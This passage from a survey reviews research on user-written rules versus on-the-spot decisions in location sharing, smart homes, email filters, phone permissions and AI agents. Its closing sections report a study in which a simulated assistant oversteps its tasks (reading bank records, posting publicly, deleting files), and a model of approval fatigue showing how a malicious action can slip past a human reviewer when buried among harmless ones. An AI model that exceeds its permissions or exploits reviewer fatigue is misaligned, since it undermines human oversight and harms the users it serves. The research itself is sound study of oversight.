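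The stronger evidence is that only 5 of the 103 respondents changed or added a rule when given the chance after rating and ranking the factors. If people had forgotten about places, the list of factors should have reminded them. Patil and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to articulate their preferences, or may not think the effort worthwhile. The stakes were low, since nobody's location was at risk and the only payment was entry in a draw for one of five $15 prizes. A person whose colleagues could really see her at the hospital would have more reason to revisit her rules.

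Some respondents, writing in everyday language, came up with rules that no settings page could apply. Twenty-six rules dealt with emergencies, usually to let people see the writer's location, but software can't easily tell what counts as an emergency. Fifteen depended on what the person was doing, such as shopping or partying. Seventeen were *ask rules*, which tell the software to check with the person each time a request comes in. Ask rules are easy to write, because she doesn't have to foresee anything, and easy to apply, but every request takes her attention.

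### Ready-made profiles

If people struggle to write rules, a designer can offer them a few complete policies, or profiles, to choose from. The Carnegie Mellon researchers made profiles from the verdicts of the 27 people in the three-week study. They used *k*-means clustering, which sorts people into a chosen number of groups with similar preferences, and turned each group's typical preferences into a profile. Adding profiles improved the fit only up to a point. For sharing with advertisers or with other members of the university, three profiles fitted much better than two, but a fourth added very little.

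Wilson, Cranshaw and colleagues, in *Privacy Manipulation and Acclimation in a Location Sharing Application*, tested the idea in 2013 with Locaccino, a location-sharing app from the same university. They randomly assigned participants to one of two ways of setting up the app. One group built rules step by step, choosing people, hours and places for each rule. The other group answered two questions based on the profiles, about which friends could always see them and which could see them only at work. Both groups could then edit their rules on the same kind of page. Every evening for three weeks, participants saw about 20 invented requests that paired a real friend's name with a place they had really been that day. They saw what their rules would have done with each request and marked whether they were satisfied. Thirty-three people completed the study.

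Over the three weeks, the rule-builders were satisfied with 82% of the outcomes and the profile group with 81%. The profile group started lower, at 70% in the first week, and reached 86% in the third, after a median of one change to their rules. Most of these changes added friends to an existing rule. People who answered two questions and made a small correction were therefore satisfied about as often as people who used the full rule language.

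However, the profile group's rules allowed 51% of the requests, while the rule-builders' allowed only 36%. The difference was clearest in the second week but lasted until the end of the study. Since participants were randomly assigned to a set-up page, the rule-builders probably didn't start out wanting more privacy than the profile group. The page seems to have influenced how much sharing people came to accept.

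Wilson and colleagues also calculated how often participants would have been comfortable sharing, regardless of their rules. The figure was 55% for the rule-builders and 67% for the profile group, though with so few people the difference could be chance. Subtracting the share of requests that people's rules allowed from the share they were comfortable with gives over-blocking minus over-permitting. For the profile group, that is 67 − 51 = 16 points. Over-blocking and over-permitting together make up the 19% of outcomes that people disliked, so over-blocking was about 17.5% and over-permitting about 1.5%. The same calculation for the rule-builders gives almost no over-permitting. These estimates are rough because the averages may not cover exactly the same requests, but they suggest that nearly all the remaining mismatches were refusals of requests that people would have allowed.

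The participants could have removed many of these refusals by loosening a rule. They saw the refusals every evening, and nearly all of them said in the final survey that the settings were easy to edit. Only five changed a rule in the last week. Wilson and colleagues suggest that either the settings couldn't express what people wanted or people got used to them. If a few too many refusals bothered them as little as withholding a location bothered Kelley's participants, leaving the rules alone was reasonable.

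The measure was also lenient. Participants saw the rule's answer before they gave their own, and the instructions explained "satisfied" as not being bothered. Someone who would be content with either answer to a request therefore counted as agreeing with her rule. This may explain why two groups with policies 15 points apart were almost equally satisfied. If so, an agreement rate of about 80% partly reflects tolerance, and the similar figures from PeopleFinder and Locaccino don't establish a natural limit on how well rules can match people's judgments.

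### What a better language leaves over

A rule language that can mention places closes part of the gap, and Baum's argument holds for that part. The language works best when a person uses it to describe ordinary cases and lets the app refuse everything else. The woman doesn't need to list the hospital, her lawyer's office and every other place she wants to keep private, because "at the office on weekdays" leaves them all out. One or two such rules bring most of the benefit of the longer policies, and they let people who hate mistakes share something, even if they would share nothing with only a switch.

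The same rule would still have failed the colleague at the station on the Thursday. To cover that case, the woman would need a rule such as "anyone I am about to meet can see where I am". That is easy to say in English, and 45 of the rules that Patil's respondents wrote mentioned a reason for the request. An app could apply her rule if it could read her calendar. But she would have to think of the rule herself, even with a longer menu or a free-text box. In PeopleFinder, going through 30 or more scenarios removed only about a quarter of the mismatches, and in Locaccino people left most of the unwanted refusals in place even when they saw them every evening.

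Learning from people's case-by-case judgments can reduce the remaining gap, at least for requests that resemble earlier ones. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Smullen, Feng and colleagues (2020) studied the same trade-off between accuracy and user effort for mobile app permissions, and researchers now try to predict the permissions people would give to AI agents. Patil and colleagues propose a simpler approach, letting people add or change a rule when a request arrives. The woman on the delayed train would then write her missing rule with the colleague's request in front of her, but she would be writing it in a hurry, for one colleague on one evening, and it might prove too broad for later requests.

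## Whether people write the rules they mean: smart homes and email filters

Suppose the woman on the delayed train does write her missing rule on the spot: "If a meeting in my calendar starts, share my location with the people invited." The colleague at the station still can't see her location, because it is half past six and the dinner starts at seven. At seven, when they are already sitting at the table, the app starts sharing her location with him. The rule has no end condition, so the app is still sharing when she goes to bed.

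She knew what she wanted, she had thought of the right factor, and the app could have applied a rule that did what she meant. But she misjudged what her sentence would make the app do. That mistake would be hard to make with the 8-to-6 rule, since anyone can tell what it does at 11 on a Tuesday. The effects of rules that trigger actions are harder to predict. Researchers have studied these rules mostly in smart homes, where people write them for lights, locks and heating.

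### Events and states

A *trigger-action rule* has the form "if this happens, do that". The best-known service for writing such rules is IFTTT, short for "if this, then that", which had millions of users a decade ago. A trigger can be an *event*, which happens at a moment, such as the doorbell ringing or the rain starting, or a *state*, which holds for a stretch of time, such as "it is raining" or "I am at work". Huang and Cakmak (2015) point out in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* that the word "if" hides this difference. It suggests that the software keeps checking a condition, whereas IFTTT waits for a signal and responds to it once.

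In *AutoTap*, Zhang, He and colleagues show the consequences with the rule "IF it begins to rain THEN close the window". In an invented example, a flat has this rule and another that opens the window when the bedroom gets warmer than 24 degrees. The owner wants fresh air whenever it is dry.

| Time | What happens | Window afterwards | What the owner wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The owner opens the window on a dry morning | Open | Open |
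| 9:10 | Rain begins and the rain rule closes the window | Closed | Closed |
| 10:40 | The bedroom passes 24 degrees and the heat rule opens the window | Open | Closed |
| 12:15 | The rain stops | Open | Open |
| 15:00 | Rain begins again and the rain rule closes the window | Closed | Closed |
| 15:20 | The rain stops | Closed | Open |

The window is open in the rain from 10:40 to 12:15. The rain rule does nothing because it triggers only when rain begins, and this rain began at 9:10. The same would happen if a visitor opened the window by hand during the shower.

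The mismatch at 15:20 has a different cause. Closing a window is what Huang and Cakmak call a *sustained action*, one that leaves a device changed until something changes it back. Sending an email takes a moment, and a coffee machine stops when the pot is full, but a closed window stays closed. An owner who expects it to reopen after the rain needs another rule.

To keep a window shut whenever it rains, a smart-home owner needs two rules. One closes the window if rain begins while it is open, and the other closes it if someone or something opens it while it is raining. It takes some practice to see that such a simple goal needs both.

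### Reading and writing rules

Early evidence on whether ordinary people can write such rules was encouraging. In 2014 Blase Ur and colleagues tested 226 people and concluded that beginners could quickly learn to write rules with several triggers or actions. Huang and Cakmak put the success rate in that work at about 80%, but objected that neither that study nor similar ones had checked whether people knew exactly how the finished rules would behave.

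In a first study, 60 people, only one of whom had ever used IFTTT, read rules and said when they would take effect. When the trigger was an event, such as the doorbell ringing, 76% of answers said that the action would start at once. When it was a state, such as "it is raining", only 37% said the action would start as soon as the state became true, and many of the others expected it at any time while the state lasted. When a rule combined an event with a state, 85% of answers gave the intended reading. People disagreed more about rules that combined two states. For a rule that applies "if it is raining and it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm", 38% expected the action at any time while both were true, and 30% expected it the moment both became true.

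People also interpreted unworkable rules too generously. A rule that runs "if it turns 10:00 am and the doorbell rings" will practically never run, because both events would have to happen at the same instant. About 7% of participants said so. Most of the rest either said it would run if both happened at exactly the same time, which is true but useless, or allowed a few minutes either way. A human assistant told to let visitors in if they ring at three would also open the door at two minutes past.

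Then 42 other people wrote rules for behaviours that Huang and Cakmak described to them, using an interface modelled on IFTTT.

| Behaviour requested | Wrote everything it needs | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| An email if someone is in the house during working hours | 30 of 42 | Leaving out the hours (8 people) |
| An email to yourself on days when you reach work by 9:00 | 12 of 42 | "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am" (21 people) |
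| Heating on when it is below 40°F outside, otherwise off | 6 of 42 | No rule to turn the heating off (27 people) |

The rule that half the participants wrote for getting to work on time would send its email only to someone who arrived at exactly nine. People who arrived early would not get it, though they deserved it most. Huang and Cakmak suspect that people think of arriving as a state that lasts all day once they are there. People probably left out the rule for turning the heating off because they thought it would go off by itself. When participants read a rule that sets the thermostat to 75°F "if it is snowing", 36% expected the heating to go off when the snow stopped and 64% expected it to stay on, so either behavior would surprise more than a third of them.

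These rates probably overstate how often people get the rules in their own homes wrong. The participants were carrying out somebody else's wishes, some of the descriptions were ambiguous, and mistakes had no consequences for them. A person whose radiators run through a warm afternoon will notice and fix the rule. But when a rule never runs, there is nothing like this to notice. The man who wrote the 9:00 rule may conclude that he is always late, and a homeowner whose motion alert can't fire may not find out until after a burglary.

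Better wording helps somewhat. Huang and Cakmak propose replacing "if" with phrases that fit the trigger, such as "when the doorbell rings" or "as long as it is snowing", and having the software warn people who combine two events. Zancanaro (2022) reports some evidence that people spot faulty rules more accurately after being given an explicit description of how the system evaluates rules. A second, observational study in the same work suggests that "when" and "while" help people tell events from states. Typing the rule in plain English doesn't remove the difficulty, because the rules that Huang and Cakmak's readers disagreed about were already in plain English.

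### Several rules at once

Each rule in a smart home may be clear to the person who wrote it, yet the rules can still be baffling in combination. Yarosh and Zave (2017), in *Locked or Not?*, studied a smart door lock with four features, some designed to keep the door locked for security and others to unlock it for convenience. Three fixed rules determined which feature prevailed. This is tidy from an engineer's perspective because the lock always behaves consistently.

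One question in *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!*, as Yarosh describes it, is whether the door is locked or unlocked when someone has driven home with a car full of groceries and is still carrying them in five minutes later. Of the participants, 87% answered wrongly. Nobody got every question right, and a lawyer came closest. The study was qualitative, so the 87% applies to its participants and is not an estimate for the public.

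The direction of the mistakes is more informative than their number. Yarosh found that people expect an automated lock to err on the side of staying locked, even where that would be less convenient. It is reasonable to want this from a lock but dangerous to assume it, because someone who wrongly believes the door is locked will go to bed and leave it unlocked. Someone who wrongly believes it is unlocked will check it or, at worst, be annoyed.

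In a larger experiment, reported in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues sorted bugs into ten classes, involving control flow (which rule sets off which), timing, and mistaken expectations about what the system does. They gave 153 people online a series of ready-made rules, half of them with a bug from one of the classes, and asked what would happen. For most of the classes, people predicted the behaviour less accurately when the bug was there. Bugs therefore add to the general difficulty of reading rules, which makes it unlikely that an author will catch the mistake by rereading.

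Finding a mistake in a rule is a separate skill from writing one, and researchers were late to study it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* as the first empirical study of how users debug trigger-action rules from beginning to end.

### Stating the result instead of the rule

If people know what they want but make mistakes when turning it into rules, software could write the rules for them. In AutoTap, the user states a *property*, something that should always or never be true, such as "the window should never be open while it is raining", and the software works out the rules.

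For the window there are four possible situations, since it is either raining or dry and the window is either open or closed. The property forbids one of them, rain with the window open. If one thing changes at a time, a home can get into that situation in only two ways: rain begins while the window is open, or the window opens while it is raining. AutoTap finds these ways in and writes a rule for each that closes the window again. In the logical notation it uses, the property is

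G(raining → window closed),

where G means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second".

The programs AutoTap produces must meet two further conditions. They must be possible, so they can't rely on stopping the rain. They must also leave permitted situations alone, so they can't keep the window shut in sunshine. Without the second condition, the safest program for any house would do nothing and let nobody do anything, much as "never allow" is the safest location rule.

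Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 78 people to either a rule interface like IFTTT's or the property interface. Each person worked on 7 of 14 tasks. People using properties gave a higher share of correct answers on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on five. It was largest where one property could replace several rules. In one task, a robot vacuum cleaner kept getting stuck on a curtain's drawstring, which lies on the floor when the curtain is open. Fewer than 5% of the people writing rules covered both ways this can happen, while more than 55% of the people using properties stated one that solved the problem. On tasks that needed only one rule, such as stopping a room from overheating, the two groups did about equally well.

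The tasks favoured properties somewhat, because the researchers had built them from properties people had asked for in an earlier survey. Participants also made new kinds of mistake. A common one with the vacuum cleaner was to pick the template saying that two things should *always* happen together when *never* was needed, so that opening the curtains would start the vacuum cleaner.

AutoTap produced working rules for 157 of the 158 sets of properties that participants stated correctly. The exception required the oven door to be both closed and locked whenever Bobbie, presumably a small child, was in the kitchen. If Bobbie walked in while the door was open, AutoTap would have needed to take two actions at once, and it could only take one. But if about half of the 78 participants used this interface, they made about 270 attempts, so they stated the properties incorrectly in roughly four attempts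 in ten.

AutoTap can also repair rules that people have already written. Zhang and colleagues damaged 10 correct programs in 25 ways, for instance by deleting a rule or changing its action. The software restored the property in 23 cases, but it undid the damage in only 13 of them. In the other ten, it found a different program that satisfied the property. One failure involved a rule that cooled a room by setting the thermostat to 75°F when the temperature passed 80°F. Changing the 75 to 81 made the rule trigger itself repeatedly, and AutoTap missed the problem because it ignores the brief moments when a rule is being triggered.

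Checking rules against a stated property guarantees only that property, not everything the author had in mind. The approach therefore depends on whether people can state the properties they want, which varies by scenario. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, McCall, Zeng and colleagues asked 447 people to write policies of this kind. In some scenarios more than 90% wrote an appropriate one, and in others nobody did. Participants also did not always see anything wrong with patterns that checking tools flag as errors.

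The original faulty rule may sometimes serve the owner better than the corrected version. Suppose she burns some toast during a downpour and opens the window to let the smoke out. The faulty rule leaves the window open because the rain has already begun, while AutoTap's corrected pair of rules closes it. Zhang and colleagues introduced their example with an "oblivious person" opening the window, but the system can't distinguish that person from one with a kitchen full of smoke. A perfect translation of the owner's property therefore removes the room for judgment that the bug had left her.

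### Rules from a record of behaviour

Another approach infers rules from what the user does rather than what she says. Zhang, He and colleagues (2020) built Trace2TAP, a system that reads a log of sensor readings and manual device operations, then searches for trigger-action rules that would have produced the same operations. It groups and ranks the candidates, and the user picks the ones she wants. If she later undoes what a rule has done, the system proposes a changed version. Policy capturing similarly recovers weights from a judge's ratings, but Trace2TAP produces rules that the user can read and refuse.

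The researchers tested the system in ten offices while developing it, then ran a field study in seven others. Participants often chose rules the system had ranked highly, but sometimes preferred rules that scored worse on the usual measures, *precision* (how often the rule is right when it acts) and *recall* (what share of the wanted actions it performs).

An invented example shows why that can be sensible. Suppose a log records a woman switching on her office light 50 times. The rule "when I come in, turn on the light" would have turned it on 60 times, including 45 of the 50 times she did, for a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%. A stricter rule that also requires the room to be dark would have turned it on 32 times, 30 of them correctly, for a precision of 94% and a recall of 60%. The stricter rule makes 22 mistakes and the first rule makes 20, but 20 of the stricter rule's mistakes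 only leave her to press a switch. If she minds an unwanted light much more than pressing a switch, the stricter rule is better. The log doesn't record how much she minds each kind of mistake, so it makes sense for Trace2TAP to leave the choice to the user.

A record of behaviour also has gaps, since it includes a smoky kitchen only if one has already occurred. It includes habits that the person would not want automated, such as forgetting to turn the heating off at night. Seven offices are a small sample, and colleagues who share a light switch may want the lights set differently.

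### Email filters

In 1989 Wendy Mackay, Thomas Malone and others studied experienced users of Information Lens, a research mail program with rules for sorting messages. They found that people without much computing experience could write useful rules, often by looking for the name of a mailing list in the address or a word in the subject line. Some rules ranked messages before people read them, and others filed messages afterwards. People used deletion rules mainly for low-priority mailing lists and hardly ever for messages addressed to them personally.

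This pattern limits the damage from a badly written rule. A filing rule that runs after its owner has read the message can at worst put it in the wrong folder, and a mistake on a low-priority list does little harm. These users had apparently coped with imperfect rules by using them where mistakes mattered little.

Email rules invite the same confusions as smart-home rules. Suppose a woman wants messages from Anna and Ben in a project folder, so she adds two conditions, "from Anna" and "from Ben". If the program requires all conditions to hold, the filter matches only messages sent by both of them, so it never moves anything. It fails silently, like the rule about 10:00 and the doorbell. Most filters also act when a message arrives, before anyone has answered it, so a rule like "remind me if nobody has answered by Thursday" has no trigger.

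That second wish is one of many like it. For *Opportunities for Automating Email Processing* (2019), Park, Zhang and colleagues used a design workshop and a survey to collect the kinds of automatic handling that people wanted, and popular mail programs could not do half of what they found. People wanted more control over what gets their attention, rules that use context from inside and outside the mailbox, and processing such as combining the replies to a message. The researchers also built a platform on which people could write small scripts for their own inboxes. This part of the gap exists because the settings are too coarse, as they were in location apps whose rules could not mention a place. A better language would have to let rules refer to the time since a message arrived and to more facts about the message.

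Email was also an early test of rules that software learns from examples. In a 2000 user study, Michael Pazzani asked people what types of learned profile they would be willing to use to filter their mail. Willingness is worth measuring because a filter is useless if nobody turns it on, but someone might accept a profile that reads well and then lose messages because of it.

### Errors of expression, errors of foresight and changes of mind

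Most of the failures so far have been *errors of expression*, in which the written rule does something its author did not expect. The 8-to-6 rule failed at the hospital because of an *error of foresight*. The woman knew exactly what the rule would do on a Tuesday morning, but she hadn't thought of a scan. In a *change of mind*, the rule once did what its author wanted but no longer does.

From outside, all three look like a disagreement between a rule and a person. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask the person, just after she writes the rule, what it will do in a particular case and what she would want it to do. The researcher could then compare her answers with what happens when the case comes up.

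| Kind of mismatch | Did she predict what the rule does? | Does she want now what she wanted then? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of expression | No | Yes | The heat rule opens the window in the rain |
| Error of foresight | Yes | Yes | The window closes on a smoky kitchen |
| Change of mind | Yes | No | She has come to like the sound of the rain |

A single case can combine two of these, and some apparent changes of mind will be noise, as in the kidney studies. The questions also have to wait until she has finished the rule. If someone mentions smoke while she is still writing, she will add an exception, and the study can't show whether she would have thought of it herself.

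Huang and Cakmak asked for predictions and the PeopleFinder researchers asked for verdicts, but they asked different people about different rules. The likely sources of the mismatches in each study can still be inferred. Huang and Cakmak's participants followed a written task, so someone else had already foreseen the situations and the participants had no time to change their minds. Almost all their mistakes were therefore errors of expression. People can easily predict what a location rule will do, so the mismatches in PeopleFinder mostly came from situations people hadn't foreseen, changes of mind, or settings too limited to express what people wanted.

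Errors of foresight seem to be common in homes too. The survey behind AutoTap asked 71 owners of smart devices for statements that should hold "at all times, with only occasional exceptions, if any". About 65% of the answers from people who saw no sample statements were blanket ones, with no conditions, such as "My thermostat should never go above 75 degrees". The figure was about 29% among people who first saw four samples. The request encouraged blanket answers, but both groups received it. A few examples were enough to make people think of conditions, which suggests that many of the blanket statements would soon have met an exception.

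Some people struggle to say what they would want automated. In *Programmable Smart Home Toolkits Should Better Address Households’ Social Needs* (2021), Salovaara, Bellucci and colleagues had families try such a toolkit for six weeks. Even with a great deal of help, the families found it hard to identify needs for automation other than social ones, which came up in every family.

This distinction affects how much weight a written rule deserves. Schauer's argument for obeying a rule even when it gives a bad result assumes that its author chose a category and accepted that it would fit some cases badly. The woman who chose "8 to 6" did this. The people who wrote "if I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am" never chose to be emailed only at exactly nine, so holding them to that wording does not respect a decision they made. Other people's reliance on a rule is a reason to follow its wording anyway,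 but people rarely rely on someone else's thermostat rules. Errors of foresight are harder to judge because the author did choose the rule, and it is debatable whether she would have wanted it to apply to exceptions she had not imagined.

A system in a real home can't question its owner about every case, and usually has only her actions to go on. If she reopens a window that a rule has just closed, the rule may never have done what she meant, or she may no longer mind a wet sill. She may also be letting out smoke, or want some air for five minutes. Trace2TAP treats an undone action as grounds for proposing a new rule. That is the right response if the old rule never did what she meant, but smoke calls for an exception, and wanting five minutes of air calls for no change.

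## Whether on-the-spot decisions are a better guide

The woman's app could have asked her each time a colleague wanted to see where she was. She would have refused in the hospital waiting room and agreed on the delayed train, without having to foresee either situation. Each answer would have been an *on-the-spot decision*, a case judgment that a person makes when a request comes up, usually in reply to a prompt. Since the rules people write in advance often fit their judgments badly, asking each time looks like the obvious remedy.

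Using her on-the-spot decisions as a guide works only if her answers to prompts show what she wants. She also decided on the spot on the Friday at 9 p.m., and she regretted it. Experiments on location sharing, phone permissions and AI agents suggest that people's answers depend partly on how and when they are asked.

### Asked first or told afterwards

Patil, Schlegel and colleagues (2014), in *Reflection or Action?*, followed 35 people, most of them students, for 15 days. Each participant named 16 people: four relatives, four friends, four colleagues and four acquaintances. For each group, the participant chose the days and hours when its members could see the participant's location. About five times a day, the participant's phone simulated a location request from one of the 16.

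The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two app versions. In one, 16 people allowed or declined each request themselves, with no reminder of their rules. In the other, 19 people were told what their rules had just done and could say that the app should have done the opposite. Across 2,034 responses, people went against their own rules nearly 65% of the time. These mismatches were almost evenly split between over-blocking (662) and over-permitting (650) overall, but the split differed greatly between the two groups.

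| Group | Rules over-blocked | Rules over-permitted | All mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided each request | 33% | 10% | 43% |
| Learned what their rules had done | 32% | 51% | 83% |

Some people decided for themselves whether to share their location, while others learned that the app had already shared it. Both groups wanted to share more than their rules allowed about a third of the time, but those who learned afterward objected five times as often. The difference was largest for requests from the people closest to them. Those who learned afterward said the rules had shared too much in 70% of requests from family, compared with 7% among those who decided for themselves.

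The 83% is hard to accept as a measure of how bad the rules were. If it were accurate, an app that did the reverse of the rules would have pleased participants 83% of the time. Locaccino's users were satisfied with more than 80% of their rules' decisions, but they could edit those rules and saw the outcomes only in the evening, while Patil's participants were told immediately about disclosures they could not change. Patil and colleagues say they are unsure why these notices provoked so many objections. They suggest either letting people veto a disclosure beforehand or telling them about it after a cooling-off period.

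The two groups also disagreed about unusual places. Participants rated how unusual it was for them to be where they were. When they called it extremely unusual, the people who decided for themselves wanted to share against their rules in 68% of cases and to refuse against them in 5%. Among the people who learned afterwards, the figures were 22% and 60%. A designer with only the first group's data would conclude that the app should share more in unusual places, and one with only the second group's data would conclude that it should share less. An unusual place can be a hospital or a new art exhibition, so neither conclusion would be safe for the woman at the hospital.

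The 43% from people who decided for themselves is the fairer comparison of rules with on-the-spot decisions, but the design made the rules look worse than they might have been. Rules could only allow access, so the app refused every request that no rule covered, which encourages over-blocking. Rules also could not be based on location, and participants could not edit them during the study, although most of those interviewed said they had felt no need to.

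The requests were simulated, which limits what the decisions can show. Interviewees said they had tried to treat the requests as real, but no colleague saw their location or found out that they had refused. The woman's trouble on the Friday came from having to refuse someone who would know she had refused. People may therefore say yes more often to real requests than they did to these.

Participants' explanations are the best evidence in favour of asking people on the spot. Some who wanted to share against their rules wrote that a friend was in the next town and might come over, or that their parents were about to drop something off. Others refused because they were tired, or because the person asking would disapprove of the place. Rules based on days and hours can't account for these reasons, and few people would think of them when writing a rule.

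### Phones that ask once

Asking people every time is impractical when software makes the requests. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), a team led by Primal Wijesekera lent 36 people Android phones that recorded every request an app made for protected data. Apps obtained people's locations, text messages or browsing histories about 5,100 times per person per day, including when the phone was idle. If each prompt took three seconds to answer, answering them all would take more than four hours a day.

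At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a request. Participants said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%, usually because the app didn't seem to need the data. One wrote, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." They wanted to block 43% of requests from apps running out of sight and 29% of requests from apps they could see. Knowing which app made a request is therefore not enough to tell whether a person would allow it, since she may be willing to share data with an app only while she is using it.

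Phone makers settled on a compromise called ask-on-first-use. The first time an app requests a type of data, the phone prompts the owner to allow or deny it, then applies her answer to every later request from that app for the same type. Her on-the-spot decision becomes a general rule, though she had only one situation in mind when she made it.

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues showed 131 people a daily prompt about a request that an app had just made and asked whether they would have allowed it. Their answers did not change what the app received. They wanted to refuse 60% of the 4,224 requests. Some prompts concerned the same app and data as an earlier one, so the researchers could compare each person's first answer with later ones.

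For the typical participant, the first answer matched 84% of the later ones, but that figure combines two groups. Just over half the participants, whom the researchers called Defaulters, allowed or refused more than 90% of requests, so their first answers were right 93% of the time. The others, called Contextuals, varied their answers more, and their first answers were right only 64% of the time. Judging from the researchers' figures, a phone that always refused would have matched the typical Contextual's answers about 56% of the time, so asking once gained them little. Asking separately for visible and hidden apps did not help either, and it produced more prompts.

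Contextuals' answers depended on whether the app was visible, so they were not simply random. Visibility made no significant difference to Defaulters. Wijesekera and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict a label from examples, on such cues and on people's past answers. After 12 prompts, its predictions matched the typical participant's answers 96.8% of the time. It cut the errors for Contextuals by 43% compared with ask-on-first-use, which would still leave about one answer in five wrong. For ten participants, the classifier was unsure of some of its predictions, and it was right only about 60% of the time. The researchers could not tell whether these people were answering at random or responding to something the classifier didn't measure.

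The classifier learned to predict people's answers to prompts, so it also learned any mistakes they made. More prompts improved its predictions, but the researchers warned that frequent prompts might make people answer out of habit, which would make their answers worse training data.

Requests from other people are rarer, so asking each time is more practical. In *reactive access control*, someone who tries to open a file without permission sends the owner a request, and the owner decides then. The idea came partly from *Access control for home data sharing* (2010), for which Mazurek, Arsenault and colleagues interviewed 33 people in 15 households. These people wanted complicated policies, and the researchers concluded that setting them in advance was often not enough. For *Exploring reactive access control* (2011), Mazurek, Klemperer and colleagues had people use a simulated version of such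 a system for a week. They found that people's preferences changed with the situation and that ordinary permission settings could hardly express them. They recommended reactive access control as one way of setting permissions among others, and acknowledged its clear disadvantages.

A person who asks for a file usually has a reason and can explain it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions such as sending messages, making purchases or deleting data. It may need permission as often as a phone app does, and each request may matter as much as a person's request for a file.

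### When people write "ask" into their rules

Users who don't want to choose between rules and prompts can write an ask rule, which tells the agent to check with them before taking certain actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how people use ask rules. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls *overreach*. They included reading the participant's bank transactions to help with the trip budget and posting publicly that the participant was travelling.

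Yan compared three ways of controlling the assistant. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, let eight through and sent the other ten, including every one that overreached, to the participant. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never", and five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

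| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent deciding, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people who had a model review actions first, but that difference was not reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Every group let nearly all the necessary actions through. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time they saved was too small and uncertain to count as a real difference.

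The rules themselves did little harm because most of them left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules and 133 ran because the participant approved them at a prompt.

Participants had sensible reasons to choose "ask". Before the day began, they had judged two examples in each category. In 53 of the 114 cases where they later chose "ask", they had given different answers to the two examples, so "allow" or "never" would have been wrong for one of them. In another 51, they had wanted the assistant to ask in both examples. The categories were also so broad that "never" could stop useful actions, and "never" rules blocked 11 necessary ones. No task that day required reading private information, so a "never" rule for that category would have stopped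 two overreach actions without blocking any necessary ones. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" there, while 23 chose "ask", but they could not have known in advance that no task would need it.

When the prompts arrived, the rule-writers approved more overreach than the other groups. The table shows the share of prompts people approved for each action.

| Overreach action | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
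|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this difference arises because people who wrote "never" did not see the prompts, so the participants who answered them were more permissive. But selection can't explain the main result. Among all the rule-writers, including those whose rules blocked actions outright, 148 of 245 overreach actions (60%) ran, compared with 40% among people who decided on each action individually.

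Yan can't say why the rule-writers approved so much. The wording of the instructions may explain the gap with the model-reviewed group. People in that group knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, so a prompt was a mild warning. Rule-writers got only the prompts they had asked for, so a prompt was no sign that anything was wrong. That doesn't explain why people who were asked to approve every action, and so had no such warning, approved the least overreach. Perhaps seeing plainly necessary actions too, such as adding the trip to a calendar, made the unnecessary ones stand out.

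Yan acknowledges several weaknesses. The study covered one scripted day with no real money, messages or files, and people might scrutinize an agent more if it bought a real lounge pass. The four categories were coarse, and narrower rules might have led to fewer "ask" choices. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment compares three whole designs and can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended. The result was similar among the earlier participants, at 25.0 points less overreach blocked, although only 16 of them had written rules. The study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to an ethics board, but participants gave informed consent and the simulation used no real accounts.

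### Approval fatigue

The usual worry about frequent prompts is *approval fatigue*, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading and approve the next one out of habit. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, imagines one safety system that sends a human reviewer five of an AI agent's actions a day and another that sends 500. By the 300th harmless request, the second system's reviewer may approve a dangerous action that the first reviewer would have caught, even though the second system seems safer.

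To make this precise, Turan assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, *C*, and loses two percentage points of reliability with each review after that, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability after *n* reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A program scores the risk of each action and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. If *C* is 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% of them at the 45th and 20% from the 65th on. A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous actions through without review, but it tires her.

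Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. With *C* at 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best threshold sent her 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. In the model, if the system sends her most routine actions, an attacker can get a malicious action approved 40% of the time by hiding it behind 50 harmless ones.

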